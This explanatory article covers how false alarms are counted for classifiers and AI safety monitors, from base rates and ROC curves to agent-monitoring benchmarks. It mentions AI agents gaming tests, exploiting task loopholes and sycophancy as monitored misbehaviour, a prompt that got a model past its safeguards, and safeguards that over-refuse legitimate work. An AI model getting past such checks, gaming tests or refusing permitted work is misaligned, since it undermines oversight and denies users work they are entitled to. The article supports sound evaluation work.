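# How false alarms are counted and priced when AI classifiers and safety monitors are evaluated

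## The two errors of a monitor, and why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

A monitor is an automated system that examines cases and raises an alert on any that look like what its operators want to find. Examples include spam filters, programs that check a company's network for intruders, hospital software that warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, and classifiers that AI companies run on chatbot conversations to catch requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. After an alert, the system may refuse a request, a person may review the case, or the system may only log the alert.

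Every such system can make two kinds of error: a miss, or false negative, when it raises no alert on a case that deserved one, and a false alarm, or false positive, when it raises an alert on a harmless case. Operators can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, so neither error alone is enough to judge a monitor by. But evaluators count false alarms in several incompatible ways and weigh them very differently, and these choices can determine which of two monitors scores better.

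### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Many monitors give each case a score that tends to be higher for harmful cases than for harmless ones. They send an alert when the score passes a threshold that the operators choose.

Errors arise because the scores of the two groups overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In the paper's invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss diseased eyes below 30 and raise false alarms for healthy eyes at or above it. Moving the threshold changes the mix of errors, but no threshold eliminates both types, because a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either a healthy or a diseased eye.

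Any case therefore ends in one of four ways. A harmful case either raises an alert (a catch, or true positive) or does not (a miss). A harmless case either raises an alert (a false alarm) or does not (a true negative). Evaluators build their basic rates from the counts of these outcomes:

- The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that raise an alert. Doctors call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall.
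- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert.
- *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct.
- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are harmful.

Suppose an AI company runs a monitor over one million exchanges a day between users and its chatbot, and 100 of those exchanges are harmful, a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. The company can choose between two monitors. Monitor A has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Monitor B has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

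| Per day | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 90 | 99 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| True negatives | about 998,900 | about 989,900 |
| All alerts | about 1,090 | about 10,100 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 1% |

About eleven in every twelve alerts from monitor A are false, as are about ninety-nine in every hundred from monitor B, even though both sets of rates would look excellent in a product sheet.

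Researchers do not agree on what "false alarm rate" means. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected the formulas that researchers on intrusion detection had published under that name. Some divided false alarms by all harmless cases, as above. Others divided them by all alerts, which gives one minus precision. Several put misses in the numerator, and a few averaged or added the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. Depending on the formula, monitor A's "false alarm rate" is 0.1%, 92%, 10%, 5% or 10.1%. Erbacher objects that a miss is not an alarm, so a formula that includes misses cannot be a correct false alarm rate. He also found that Mishra and colleagues had compared detectors using figures computed in these different ways, without noting the difference.

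### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but flags more harmless ones. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast-cancer screening. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5% might detect 80 of every 100 cancers and flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those numbers to 95 and 50.

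The 15-point rise in detection applies to women with cancer, and the 30-point rise in false alarms applies to the much larger group of healthy women. If one woman in 200 has cancer, there are 19,900 healthy women for every 100 with cancer, so the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and raises almost 6,000 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold may still be worthwhile, but the percentages make it look like 15 more cancers found for 30 more false alarms, which many people would accept at once.

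Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The name refers to electronic receivers. After the Second World War, radar and sonar operators had to pick weak signals out of clutter, and a group at the University of Michigan studied the problem, according to Acoustics Today (2015). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, reduced it to an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the psychologists Tanner, Swets and Green then applied the mathematics to psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli. The resulting work, known as signal detection theory, separates how well an observer can tell two conditions apart from how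 readily the observer says yes. Medicine and machine learning adopted its methods.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a few properties of the ROC curve that matter for comparing monitors. Every curve runs from the corner where the monitor never raises an alert, with the detection and false-alarm rates both at zero, to the corner where it always does, with both at 100%. Raising alerts at random gives a point on the straight line between those corners, so a monitor is worth having only if its curve lies above that line. A good monitor's curve also shouldn't dip below the straight line between any two of its points, because an operator could reach any point on that line by choosing at random, case by case, which of the two thresholds to apply.

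On this plot, monitor B lies above and to the right of monitor A. It detects more harmful exchanges but also raises more false alarms, so neither monitor is better on both measures. They could even be the same classifier, with a strict threshold for A and a lenient one for B. The plot also doesn't show prevalence. Monitor A occupies the same point whether one exchange in two is harmful or one in ten thousand, although a far larger share of its alerts is correct in the first case.

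### Why most alerts on rare harms are false

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the rates to precision. Write *p* for the prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Harmful cases that raise an alert make up a share *pd* of all cases. Harmless cases make up a share 1 − *p*, and a fraction *f* of them raise an alert, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. Precision is the harmful part of that total:

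$$\text{precision} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

For monitor A this is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999), or about 8.3%. For monitor B it is just under 1%.

The same rule is easier to grasp in odds. Before any alert, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, which is 900 for monitor A and 99 for monitor B. A factor of 900 is strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 11. An alert from monitor B raises them to 1 to 101.

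The formula also shows that large gains in precision have to come from a lower false-alarm rate, because *d* cannot exceed 100%. If monitor A caught every harmful exchange, with its false-alarm rate unchanged, its precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%. If it still caught 90% but its false-alarm rate fell tenfold, its precision would rise to about 47%. As a rule of thumb for rare harms, half the alerts will be correct only when the false-alarm rate is as low as the prevalence multiplied by the detection rate. For monitor A that means 0.009%, or about 90 false alarms in a million exchanges.

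Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, the automated search for attackers in a computer system's records. He began with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy. These are the same figures as monitor B's. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to focus on the 99% and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

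Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are part of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct. At that false-alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% lowers the share only to 58%, so precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation would see about 100 false alarms a day (he groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each), and at best 2% of its alerts would be real. One security officer might manage to look through a hundred alerts a day, but Axelsson worried that the officer would eventually stop believing them.

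He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. He therefore wanted developers to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to find, because almost any number of false alarms looks small compared with the number of harmless events.

When harm is rare, nearly every case without an alert is harmless, whichever detector is used. About one in 100,000 of the exchanges that monitor A doesn't flag is harmful. That rate is low largely because only one in 10,000 of all exchanges was harmful to begin with.

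### How far the argument reaches

The algebra is undisputed, but how much it matters in a given case depends on the prevalence of intrusions, which Axelsson assumed, noting that figures on real attempts were hard to get. He also treated all intrusions as equally difficult to detect. When he compared his requirement with published test results, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the target. He doubted that even the good results would hold outside the laboratory. In one major evaluation, the attacks varied between training and testing, but he suspected that the ordinary background traffic did not, which would have made false alarms easier to avoid.

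Later work suggests that the problem outlasted the detectors Axelsson examined. Two decades later, Erbacher judged that most published detectors of the kind Axelsson worried about still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. For a network receiving 2.5 terabytes of traffic a day, he assumed that 0.37% of data packets would raise a false alarm, which was close to the best result he had found, and calculated about 443,000 false alarms an hour. Counting by packet makes the total about as large as it could be, and Erbacher concedes that counting whole sessions would give a lower one. Practitioners also still fail to anticipate the problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a machine-learning detector for malicious commands whose developers got far more false positives than they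 had expected and only later traced them to the base rate.

Test sets can hide this effect. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour by other AI systems, such as writing insecure code or gaming a test. They report a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, give an unambiguous formula for each, and find that monitors with fewer misses tend to have more false alarms. Their test set pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign answer to the same task, so exactly half the cases are harmful. This is a sensible way to measure the two rates, but on a set with that balance monitor A would have a precision of 99.9% and monitor B 99%, and readers couldn't tell from those figures how much lower precision would be if only 1 case in 10,000 were harmful. The false-alarm rate itself may also change if everyday harmless cases are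 easier or harder to tell from misbehaviour than the benign answers in the test.

A monitor with 8% precision is still useful, and it may be an extremely good way to decide which exchanges to review. Someone who reads monitor A's 1,090 alerts finds 90 harmful exchanges, while someone who reads 1,090 exchanges picked at random will most likely find none. But low precision means that an alert can't be treated as proof, and that automatic punishment based on one is very hard to defend.

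Monitor B catches nine more harmful exchanges a day than Monitor A and flags about 9,000 more harmless ones, so the choice between them depends on what the company counts as a false alarm and how many it would accept to avoid one miss. The *Living-off-the-Land* paper would favour B, since it prefers giving analysts extra false positives to sift through over risking a missed attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. If a false alarm is a log entry that nobody reads, the extra 9,000 do almost no harm and B is clearly better. If each one blocks a paying customer or takes ten minutes of a reviewer's day, A may be better, even though the detection rates and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases.

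## What counts as one false alarm

Monitor A's figure of about 1,000 false alarms a day depends on what makes an alert false, what counts as one case, and which total the false alarms are divided by. Changing any of these choices gives a different figure for the same monitor on the same traffic, sometimes hundreds of times higher.

### Wrong alerts and unwanted alerts

An alert can be factually wrong, as when a monitor reports an attack that did not happen. A nuisance alert is factually correct but needs no action, because the activity it reports is permitted, already known or not worth anyone's time.

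Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found security analysts making this distinction themselves. They surveyed 20 people and interviewed 21 who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network and review alerts from its security software. The title comes from a lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. But the interviewees did not all mean the same thing by the term. One incident responder used "false alarm" only when nothing relevant to security had happened, and "benign trigger" when the software had correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Outdated copies of Java are a typical benign trigger. The software correctly reports that they are vulnerable, but many companies knowingly keep running them, so it produces a large number of alerts.

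Whether an alarm counts as false sometimes depends on what the customer knows. An engineer at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said that when a customer already knows about the activity, the alarm is a false positive "in that sense". The label can therefore change after a phone call, even if the network and the software stay the same. One team investigated heavy traffic to an outside company before learning that its customer had recently bought that company.

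Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the software works. The distinction is convincing, but the evidence for "most" is weaker, because it comes from what analysts, chiefly the incident responder, remembered and not from a count of alarms. The interviewees came from seven centres, most of them British and most in the security sector, which the researchers reached through their own contacts. Still, the distinction may explain a puzzle that prompted the study. Kokulu and colleagues had found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a significant problem, whereas 14 of the 20 people in the new survey agreed that their tools frequently produced them. Analysts who mean different things by "false positive" could easily give both answers.

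Whether an alert is wrong or only a nuisance also depends on what the alert means. One interviewee had a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command, so every sale sets off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that passes unauthorized commands to a database. The alert is wrong if it means "someone is attacking the database", but correct and merely unwanted if it means "these words appeared in the traffic". A vendor could turn many false alarms into nuisance alerts just by wording the alerts more cautiously.

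The choice greatly affects monitor A's results. Suppose that 600 of its 1,000 daily false alarms come from exchanges that do discuss dangerous material, but with a toxicology student or a novelist. If the company counts only the other 400 as false, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the share of correct alerts rises from 8% to 63%. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier recognises dangerous material has good reason to separate the 600 from the 400. The distinction makes no difference to the reviewer who has to open all 1,000, or to the student whose question the system refuses.

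Evaluators also have to decide whether an alert about a failed attack is a false alarm. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Limin Yang, Zhi Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations centre over four years. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in that time, which is about ten million alerts for each. An evaluator who counted only successful attacks as real would call nearly all of those alerts false, including any that correctly reported a failed break-in attempt. Alahmadi and colleagues would not count such an alert as a benign trigger, because somebody malicious caused it.

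### Cases on which the labels disagree

Someone has to decide which cases are harmful before anyone can count errors, and competent judges differ. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) faced this problem in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* when they built a test set for monitors of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email and web search. For each harmful task, they needed to find the message where the agent first committed to doing something harmful. They had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 identify it, with written instructions on what counted as harm and the option to answer that there was no such message.

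Two instances of Claude Opus 5 picked the same message on 37 of 40 sampled tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, agreed with the original rating on only 27. The two companies' models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all, rather than about where it happened. These raters are AIs, so the results don't directly measure agreement among human experts, but they suggest that agreement between two very similar judges is weak evidence that a label is right.

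Claude Opus 5 also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts built from tasks labeled harmful in the source dataset. An alert on one of those 105 counts as a correct detection under the dataset's label but as a false alarm under Claude Opus 5's rating. Pramod and colleagues exclude these transcripts from their detection and timing figures but include them when measuring how well the scores separate harmful tasks from harmless ones.

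Doubtful labels distort results most when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one in every 1,000 cases listed as harmless in a test set is really harmful. A flawless monitor would flag those cases and be given a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same as monitor A's. On live traffic, if a second reviewer decided that 50 of monitor A's 1,000 false alarms were actually harmful, its precision would rise from 8% to 13%. An evaluator can drop the disputed cases, but these are likely to be the hardest, so every monitor will look better without them. Calculating the figures both ways is more informative because it shows readers how much the results depend on the disputed cases.

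### The flag rate as a stand-in

A company running a monitor on live traffic usually has no labels at all. Nobody is going to read a million exchanges a day. The company can, however, count its alerts at almost no cost, and so it can report the flag rate, which is the share of all cases that raise an alert. With *p* for prevalence, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, as before:

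$$\text{flag rate} = pd + (1-p)f = f + p(d-f)$$

The flag rate is therefore at least as high as the false-alarm rate whenever *d* ≥ *f*, which is true of any monitor that does no worse than chance. The excess, *p*(*d* − *f*), is never larger than the prevalence. For monitor A, the flag rate is about 0.109% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so the flag rate is a very good stand-in. If one exchange in 20 were harmful, the flag rate would be about 4.6%, which is still a valid upper limit but is 46 times the false-alarm rate and of very little use to the company.

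Researchers in AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if an AI system works against its operators, have limited the share of all traffic that people must review. Pramod and colleagues instead limit the share of harmless tasks that raise a flag. They point out that the two limits coincide in deployment, because misuse is rare there and most flagged traffic is harmless.

The flag rate also avoids disputes over labels. Wrong, nuisance and disputed alerts all count as flags, so however they are labeled, there cannot be more false alarms than flags. But a low flag rate does not show that a monitor is good, since a monitor that never raises an alert has a flag rate of zero. The flag rate and the false alarm rate must also use the same unit, because a flag rate per message does not put the same limit on the share of conversations that contain a false alarm.

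### One message, one session, one user

An evaluator can count false alarms per message, task step, whole task, session, user or day. The longer the unit, the more chances the monitor has to raise a false alarm.

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each harmless query with probability *f*, and that the errors are independent of one another. The probability that it leaves one query alone is 1 − *f*, and the probability that it leaves all *n* queries in a session alone is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

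$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of queries (one in 2,000), the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 queries is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9% (roughly one session in 20). The table applies the formula to this filter and to monitors A and B, for users who have ten exchanges a day.

| Harmless unit | Exchanges | 0.05% filter | Monitor A | Monitor B |
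|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 1 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |
| A user's day | 10 | 0.5% | 1% | 9.6% |
| A long session | 100 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| A user's year | 3,650 | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The figures in each column all describe the same monitor. A company could truthfully say that monitor A wrongly flags one exchange in 1,000, and a critic could reply that it will wrongly flag nearly every regular user within a year.

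The formula also gives the per-query rate needed to meet a limit set for whole sessions. To keep false alarms to 1% of 100-query sessions, a filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per query. Pramod and colleagues count by whole task, so one flag anywhere in a harmless task makes the task a false positive, and they allow this for at most 10% of harmless tasks. Harmless tasks in the main part of their test set average about 28 messages. If errors were independent, a monitor that scored every message could wrongly flag only about 0.4% of messages before it reached the 10% limit.

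In practice, errors are not independent. Dependence does not change the average number of false alarms per session, which is 100 × 0.05% = 0.05, but it does change how many sessions have at least one. If the sessions with false alarms averaged five each, only 1% of sessions would have any. The share would be lowest, at 0.05%, if the monitor flagged either every query in a session or none, and highest, at 5%, if no session had more than one false alarm. The 4.9% from the formula is therefore close to the worst case, and the true figure could be far lower.

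False alarms are likely to cluster, because one harmless cause can set off many of them. The furniture shop's alarm goes off at every sale. Another team interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues saw a flood of unusual network traffic, which came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about. Several of the AI monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested reread the whole conversation at every step, so they can flag the same innocent phrase repeatedly.

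When false alarms cluster, most users see fewer of them and a few users see many more. Suppose that all the 0.05% filter's false alarms fall on the 1% of users who work in subjects close to the forbidden ones, such as vaccine research. The filter then wrongly stops 5% of those users' queries. Only about 1% of all 100-query sessions contain a false alarm, instead of the 4.9% the formula predicts, but for those users more than 99% of sessions do. An operator can check for clustering by comparing the share of sessions with at least one flag against the formula's prediction. If the observed share is much lower, the flags are clustering, and the next step is to find out which users they affect.

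Merging alerts also makes it harder to define one false alarm. In the security centres that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, individual tools produce alerts, and a central system combines related ones into a single alarm for an analyst to examine. Ten false alerts about one misconfigured server might reach the analyst as one false alarm.

### A share of harmless cases or a share of alerts

Erbacher found that researchers used "false alarm rate" both for the share of harmless cases that raise an alert and for the share of alerts that are false. For monitor A, the first is 0.1% and the second is 92%. The confusion continues in work on AI monitors.

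Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined alarms from monitors that read the record of an AI agent's actions and judge whether the agent behaved safely. They report that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs, and they call this a high false-positive rate. The figure is the false share of alerts, because its denominator is the number of alarms. It does not mean that the monitors flagged around half of all safe runs, as a false-positive rate under the usual definition would. The table shows their four main results alongside two from a larger test they ran on another benchmark.

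| Monitor | Benchmark | Alarms | On safe runs | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | ATBench | 56 | 30 | 54% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | ATBench | 76 | 44 | 58% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | TraceSafe | 269 | 122 | 45% |
| StepGuard (4B) | TraceSafe | 109 | 43 | 39% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 2,427 | 213 | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 1,627 | 425 | 26% |

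The 4B version of AgentDoG has a false share of 45% on one benchmark and 9% on another. Granite Guardian's false share is 58% on the first and 26% on the second. Some of the difference may come from how hard the tasks are to judge. The ATBench samples are also small, so the 54%, which is based on 56 alarms, has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. But the false share also depends on the proportion of runs that were safe, so it would differ between benchmarks with different proportions even if each monitor's error rates were the same on both.

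To judge a monitor by the share of its alarms that are false, a reader also needs to know what share of the test runs were safe. For a monitor that raises alarms at random, the two shares are equal. On ATBench, 58% of Granite Guardian's alarms were false. If 58% of the runs were safe, those alarms would carry no information. If 99% were safe, the same result would be impressive, because an alarm would have multiplied the odds of unsafe behaviour by about 70.

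The Agent-SafetyBench results also put a lower limit on AgentDoG's false-alarm rate. Yan and colleagues ran 1,400 test cases with three random seeds, which makes 4,200 runs if each case ran once per seed. AgentDoG correctly flagged 2,214 unsafe runs, so at most 1,986 runs were safe, and its 213 false alarms amount to at least 11% of them. Only 9% of its alerts were false, which is lower than the false-alarm rate because the benchmark contains so much unsafe behaviour. On live traffic, however, a monitor with an 11% false-alarm rate would raise about 110,000 false alarms a day on the running example's million exchanges, against at most 100 catches, so over 99.9% of its alerts would be false. Real traffic would surely differ from the benchmark in other ways too, but neither 9% nor 45% is a sensible guess at the share of a reviewer's alerts that would be false.

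The share of alarms that are false also depends on the subject matter. On Agent-SafetyBench, 54% of the alarms about unsafe information and misinformation were false, compared with 9% of those about harmful or vulnerable code. A company whose users mostly write software would therefore have a different share of false alarms from one whose users mostly ask about the news.

Yan and colleagues trained a second model to rank alarms so that reviewers could find the false ones quickly. The monitors' own scores were of little use for this because false and genuine alarms had similar scores. The training used 40 runs per setting that they knew to be safe and no labels on the alarms themselves. Of the first 27 alarms in the model's ranking, out of 510, about 23 were false, compared with 12 when they ranked by the monitors' scores and about 13 expected from a random pick. The ranking doesn't remove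 any alarms, so the monitors' false share stays the same, but a count taken after review would be lower. If reviewers checked the top 104 alarms and removed the expected 65 false ones, 43% of the unreviewed alarms would be false, compared with 47% of the original 510. The difference is modest, but it is another reason to state whether the count was made before or after review.

Both denominators are valid. Users need the false-alarm rate if they want to know the chance that an innocent request will set off the monitor, while reviewers need the false share if they want to know the chance that the next alert will be false. A paper can mislead readers by reporting one under the other's name, or by reporting the false share without the prevalence.

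### A flag before anything harmful has happened

So far, each case has been either harmful or harmless from start to finish. But an agent's task can start out harmless and turn harmful partway through, so whether an alert counts as a false alarm can also depend on when it is raised.

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In the harmful ones, either the user is pursuing a harmful goal or someone else has planted a harmful instruction in material that the agent reads. The monitor gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10 as it reads through a transcript, and the first score to reach the threshold counts as its flag. The flag earns credit only if it falls inside the *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it executes the overall goal. In one 72-message example, the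 agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and completes the harmful goal at message 68. A flag at message 14 is early, one from 25 to 68 earns credit, and one at 71 is late.

This splits the ordinary detection rate into three parts:

$$\text{detection rate} = \text{early} + \text{in the window} + \text{late}$$

The authors look for the monitor and threshold with the largest middle part, provided that at most 10% of harmless tasks raise a flag at any point.

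Splitting detections into early, in-window and late makes good monitors look much worse. One monitor used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to judge the intent of the whole conversation so far, on tasks where a user's requests gradually add up to something harmful. With a threshold chosen on separate harmless tasks, it flagged 94% of the harmful tasks, but 89% were flagged early, 4% in the window and 1% late. The best Gemma monitor by this measure first picked out suspicious quotations and then scored them. It flagged 92% of harmful tasks, 38% in the window and 52% early.

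Under this scoring, an early flag earns no credit as a catch. It also doesn't count towards the 10% limit on false alarms, which covers only harmless tasks.

The case for counting an early flag as a catch is that the task did turn out to be harmful, and stopping it early is better than stopping it late. A monitor also couldn't succeed by flagging everything at the first message, because it would exceed the limit on false alarms for harmless tasks. The authors examined 21 early flags and judged that 18 fell on preparation for the harm, such as drafting a deceptive message. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, because the label put the start of the harmful window slightly too late. One was a plain mistake. The sample is small and an AI model helped judge it, but most of these flags seem to have been raised for good reason.

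The flag could be counted as a false alarm because people also draft messages and look up information for innocent purposes. When the monitor raised it, the agent had not yet done anything harmful under the authors' own instructions, so if the flag blocks the task, the operator is acting on a prediction of harm.

One direct test of this uses "refusal twins", which are copies of harmful transcripts up to a certain point, after which the agent refuses to continue. When the agent refuses at the first harmful step, it never does anything harmful, so any flag on the twin counts as a false positive. The monitor's scores on the shared text are identical, so an early flag on the original also appears at the same message in the twin. That flag counts as early on the original but as a false positive on the twin, only because of what the agent did afterwards.

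On most of the AI models tested, monitors told to judge the agent's latest action flagged between 28% and 48% of these twins, at thresholds chosen to flag no more than 10% of ordinary harmless tasks. The monitor that judged the intent of the conversation flagged 95% of them when it ran on Gemma. It gave the refusal itself an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because an agent's refusal to help with a fraud confirms that someone wanted to commit one.

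Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. If it is meant to stop agents from doing harm, the flags in the twins are false alarms, because the agent was about to stop by itself. Pramod and colleagues consistently count them this way. But someone in the twins may still have been trying to get a harmful task done, so a company looking for accounts to suspend could reasonably count many of the same flags as correct and get far fewer false alarms.

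To judge flags on preparation, it would help to know how often such preparation leads to harm. Suppose a monitor flags 200 tasks a day because of how they begin. If 150 of them lead to harm, it would be odd to call the flags false. If only two do, the monitor gives two useful warnings and 198 groundless ones, and blocking all 200 tasks would be very hard to justify. A benchmark can't supply this rate, because its builders decide how many tasks of each kind to include. The action that follows a flag also matters. If a reviewer only watches the task more closely, flagging early is an advantage, and a scoring rule that gives no credit for it is too strict.

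Credit also depends heavily on exactly where the window opens. The intent-judging monitor often missed the window by one message because it flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful message. When the authors counted only its scores on the agent's own messages, its credit rose from 4% to 16%. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the two-stage monitor's credit from 38% to 58%, and opening it 16 messages sooner brought every monitor they compared this way to between 70% and 85%.

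## Whether an evaluation counts a false alarm as a failure

After defining a false alarm, an evaluator has to decide whether false alarms should lower a monitor's score. Some evaluations leave them out, some list them next to the misses, and some subtract them from a single total. If only catches count, monitor B beats monitor A by 99 to 90 a day, and its 10,000 false alarms don't affect its score. If the evaluator lists both errors, neither monitor is better on both. If the evaluator subtracts false alarms, the winner depends on how much is subtracted for each one.

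### Reporting detection alone

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also admits that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, but it gives no figure. The increase could be one extra false alarm in a thousand coding sessions or one in five. Because the 99% figure doesn't count false alarms, a classifier that blocked every request about code would score at least as well.

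It isn't clear that the requests counted in the 99% were dangerous. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A block within this margin is a success if the test is whether the classifier followed its instructions, but a false alarm if the test is whether the request was harmful. Anthropic calls such blocks false positives.

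### Reporting both errors

Yang and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately in AutoMonitor-Bench, their test of language models as monitors of AI misbehaviour. They treat the miss rate as the measure of safety, since every miss is misbehaviour that goes undetected. They use the false-alarm rate to measure the burden of operating the monitor, because false alarms trigger needless interventions and can overwhelm the people who oversee the system.

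One of their experiments shows how much false-alarm rates can change the verdict on a monitor. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different kinds of misbehaviour to see whether it became a better monitor. After training on question-answering examples of sycophancy and bias, in which an AI lets a hint or a social cue sway its answer, the monitor missed very little in almost every category of the test. It would look excellent if only miss rates were reported, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign answers. Training on insecure code produced a more useful but much narrower monitor. Its miss rate on that kind of code fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of the coding cases in which an AI exploited a loophole in its task.

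The wording of the monitor's instructions also affected both kinds of error. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. The researchers suspect that the requirement encourages a monitor to read too much into any passage that mentions misbehaviour.

Monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, but the relationship was only moderate. The correlation between the two rates across the 22 models was −0.54, so one rate accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. Many of the models were worse than another model on both rates, and a reader can reject those without weighing misses against false alarms. To choose among the rest, a reader has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

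### Deducting false alarms within one score

A benchmark score can include the effect of false alarms without reporting them separately. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports results for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with its safeguards switched on. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer, both models scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. On most of the other benchmarks, an older Opus model finished the interrupted task and its answer counted. If the benchmark tasks are legitimate work, each intervention is a false alarm. It loses all credit for the task on OSWorld 2.0, but on most of the other benchmarks it lowers the score only to the extent that the Opus model does worse.

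Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks, its safeguards interrupt one task in ten at random, and the fallback model solves 40%. With the same safeguards, the score is 54% if interrupted tasks count as failures, 58% if the fallback's answers count, and 60% if the evaluator drops the interrupted tasks.

Comparing the same model under different safeguards can sometimes give an estimate of how much false alarms lower its score. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the stricter safeguards may have lowered the score by about five points, though some of the gap could be chance.

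When an evaluation scores each intervention as zero, those zeros can outweigh everything else in the result. The personal blog rentierdigital describes a rerun of BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, just after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier. The debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks, nine went to the fallback model and were scored as zero. The source is weak, and its account must be incomplete, because a plain average with nine zeros in twelve could not exceed 25. But if the account is roughly right, the score mostly reflects how often the classifier intervened and very little of how well Fable 5 debugs. Some contests for finding software vulnerabilities explicitly subtract points for wrong reports.

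### How refusing a harmless request became a measured failure

A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a safety test that contains only harmful requests. Researchers responded by building tests for over-refusal, where a model or its filter declines a harmless request.

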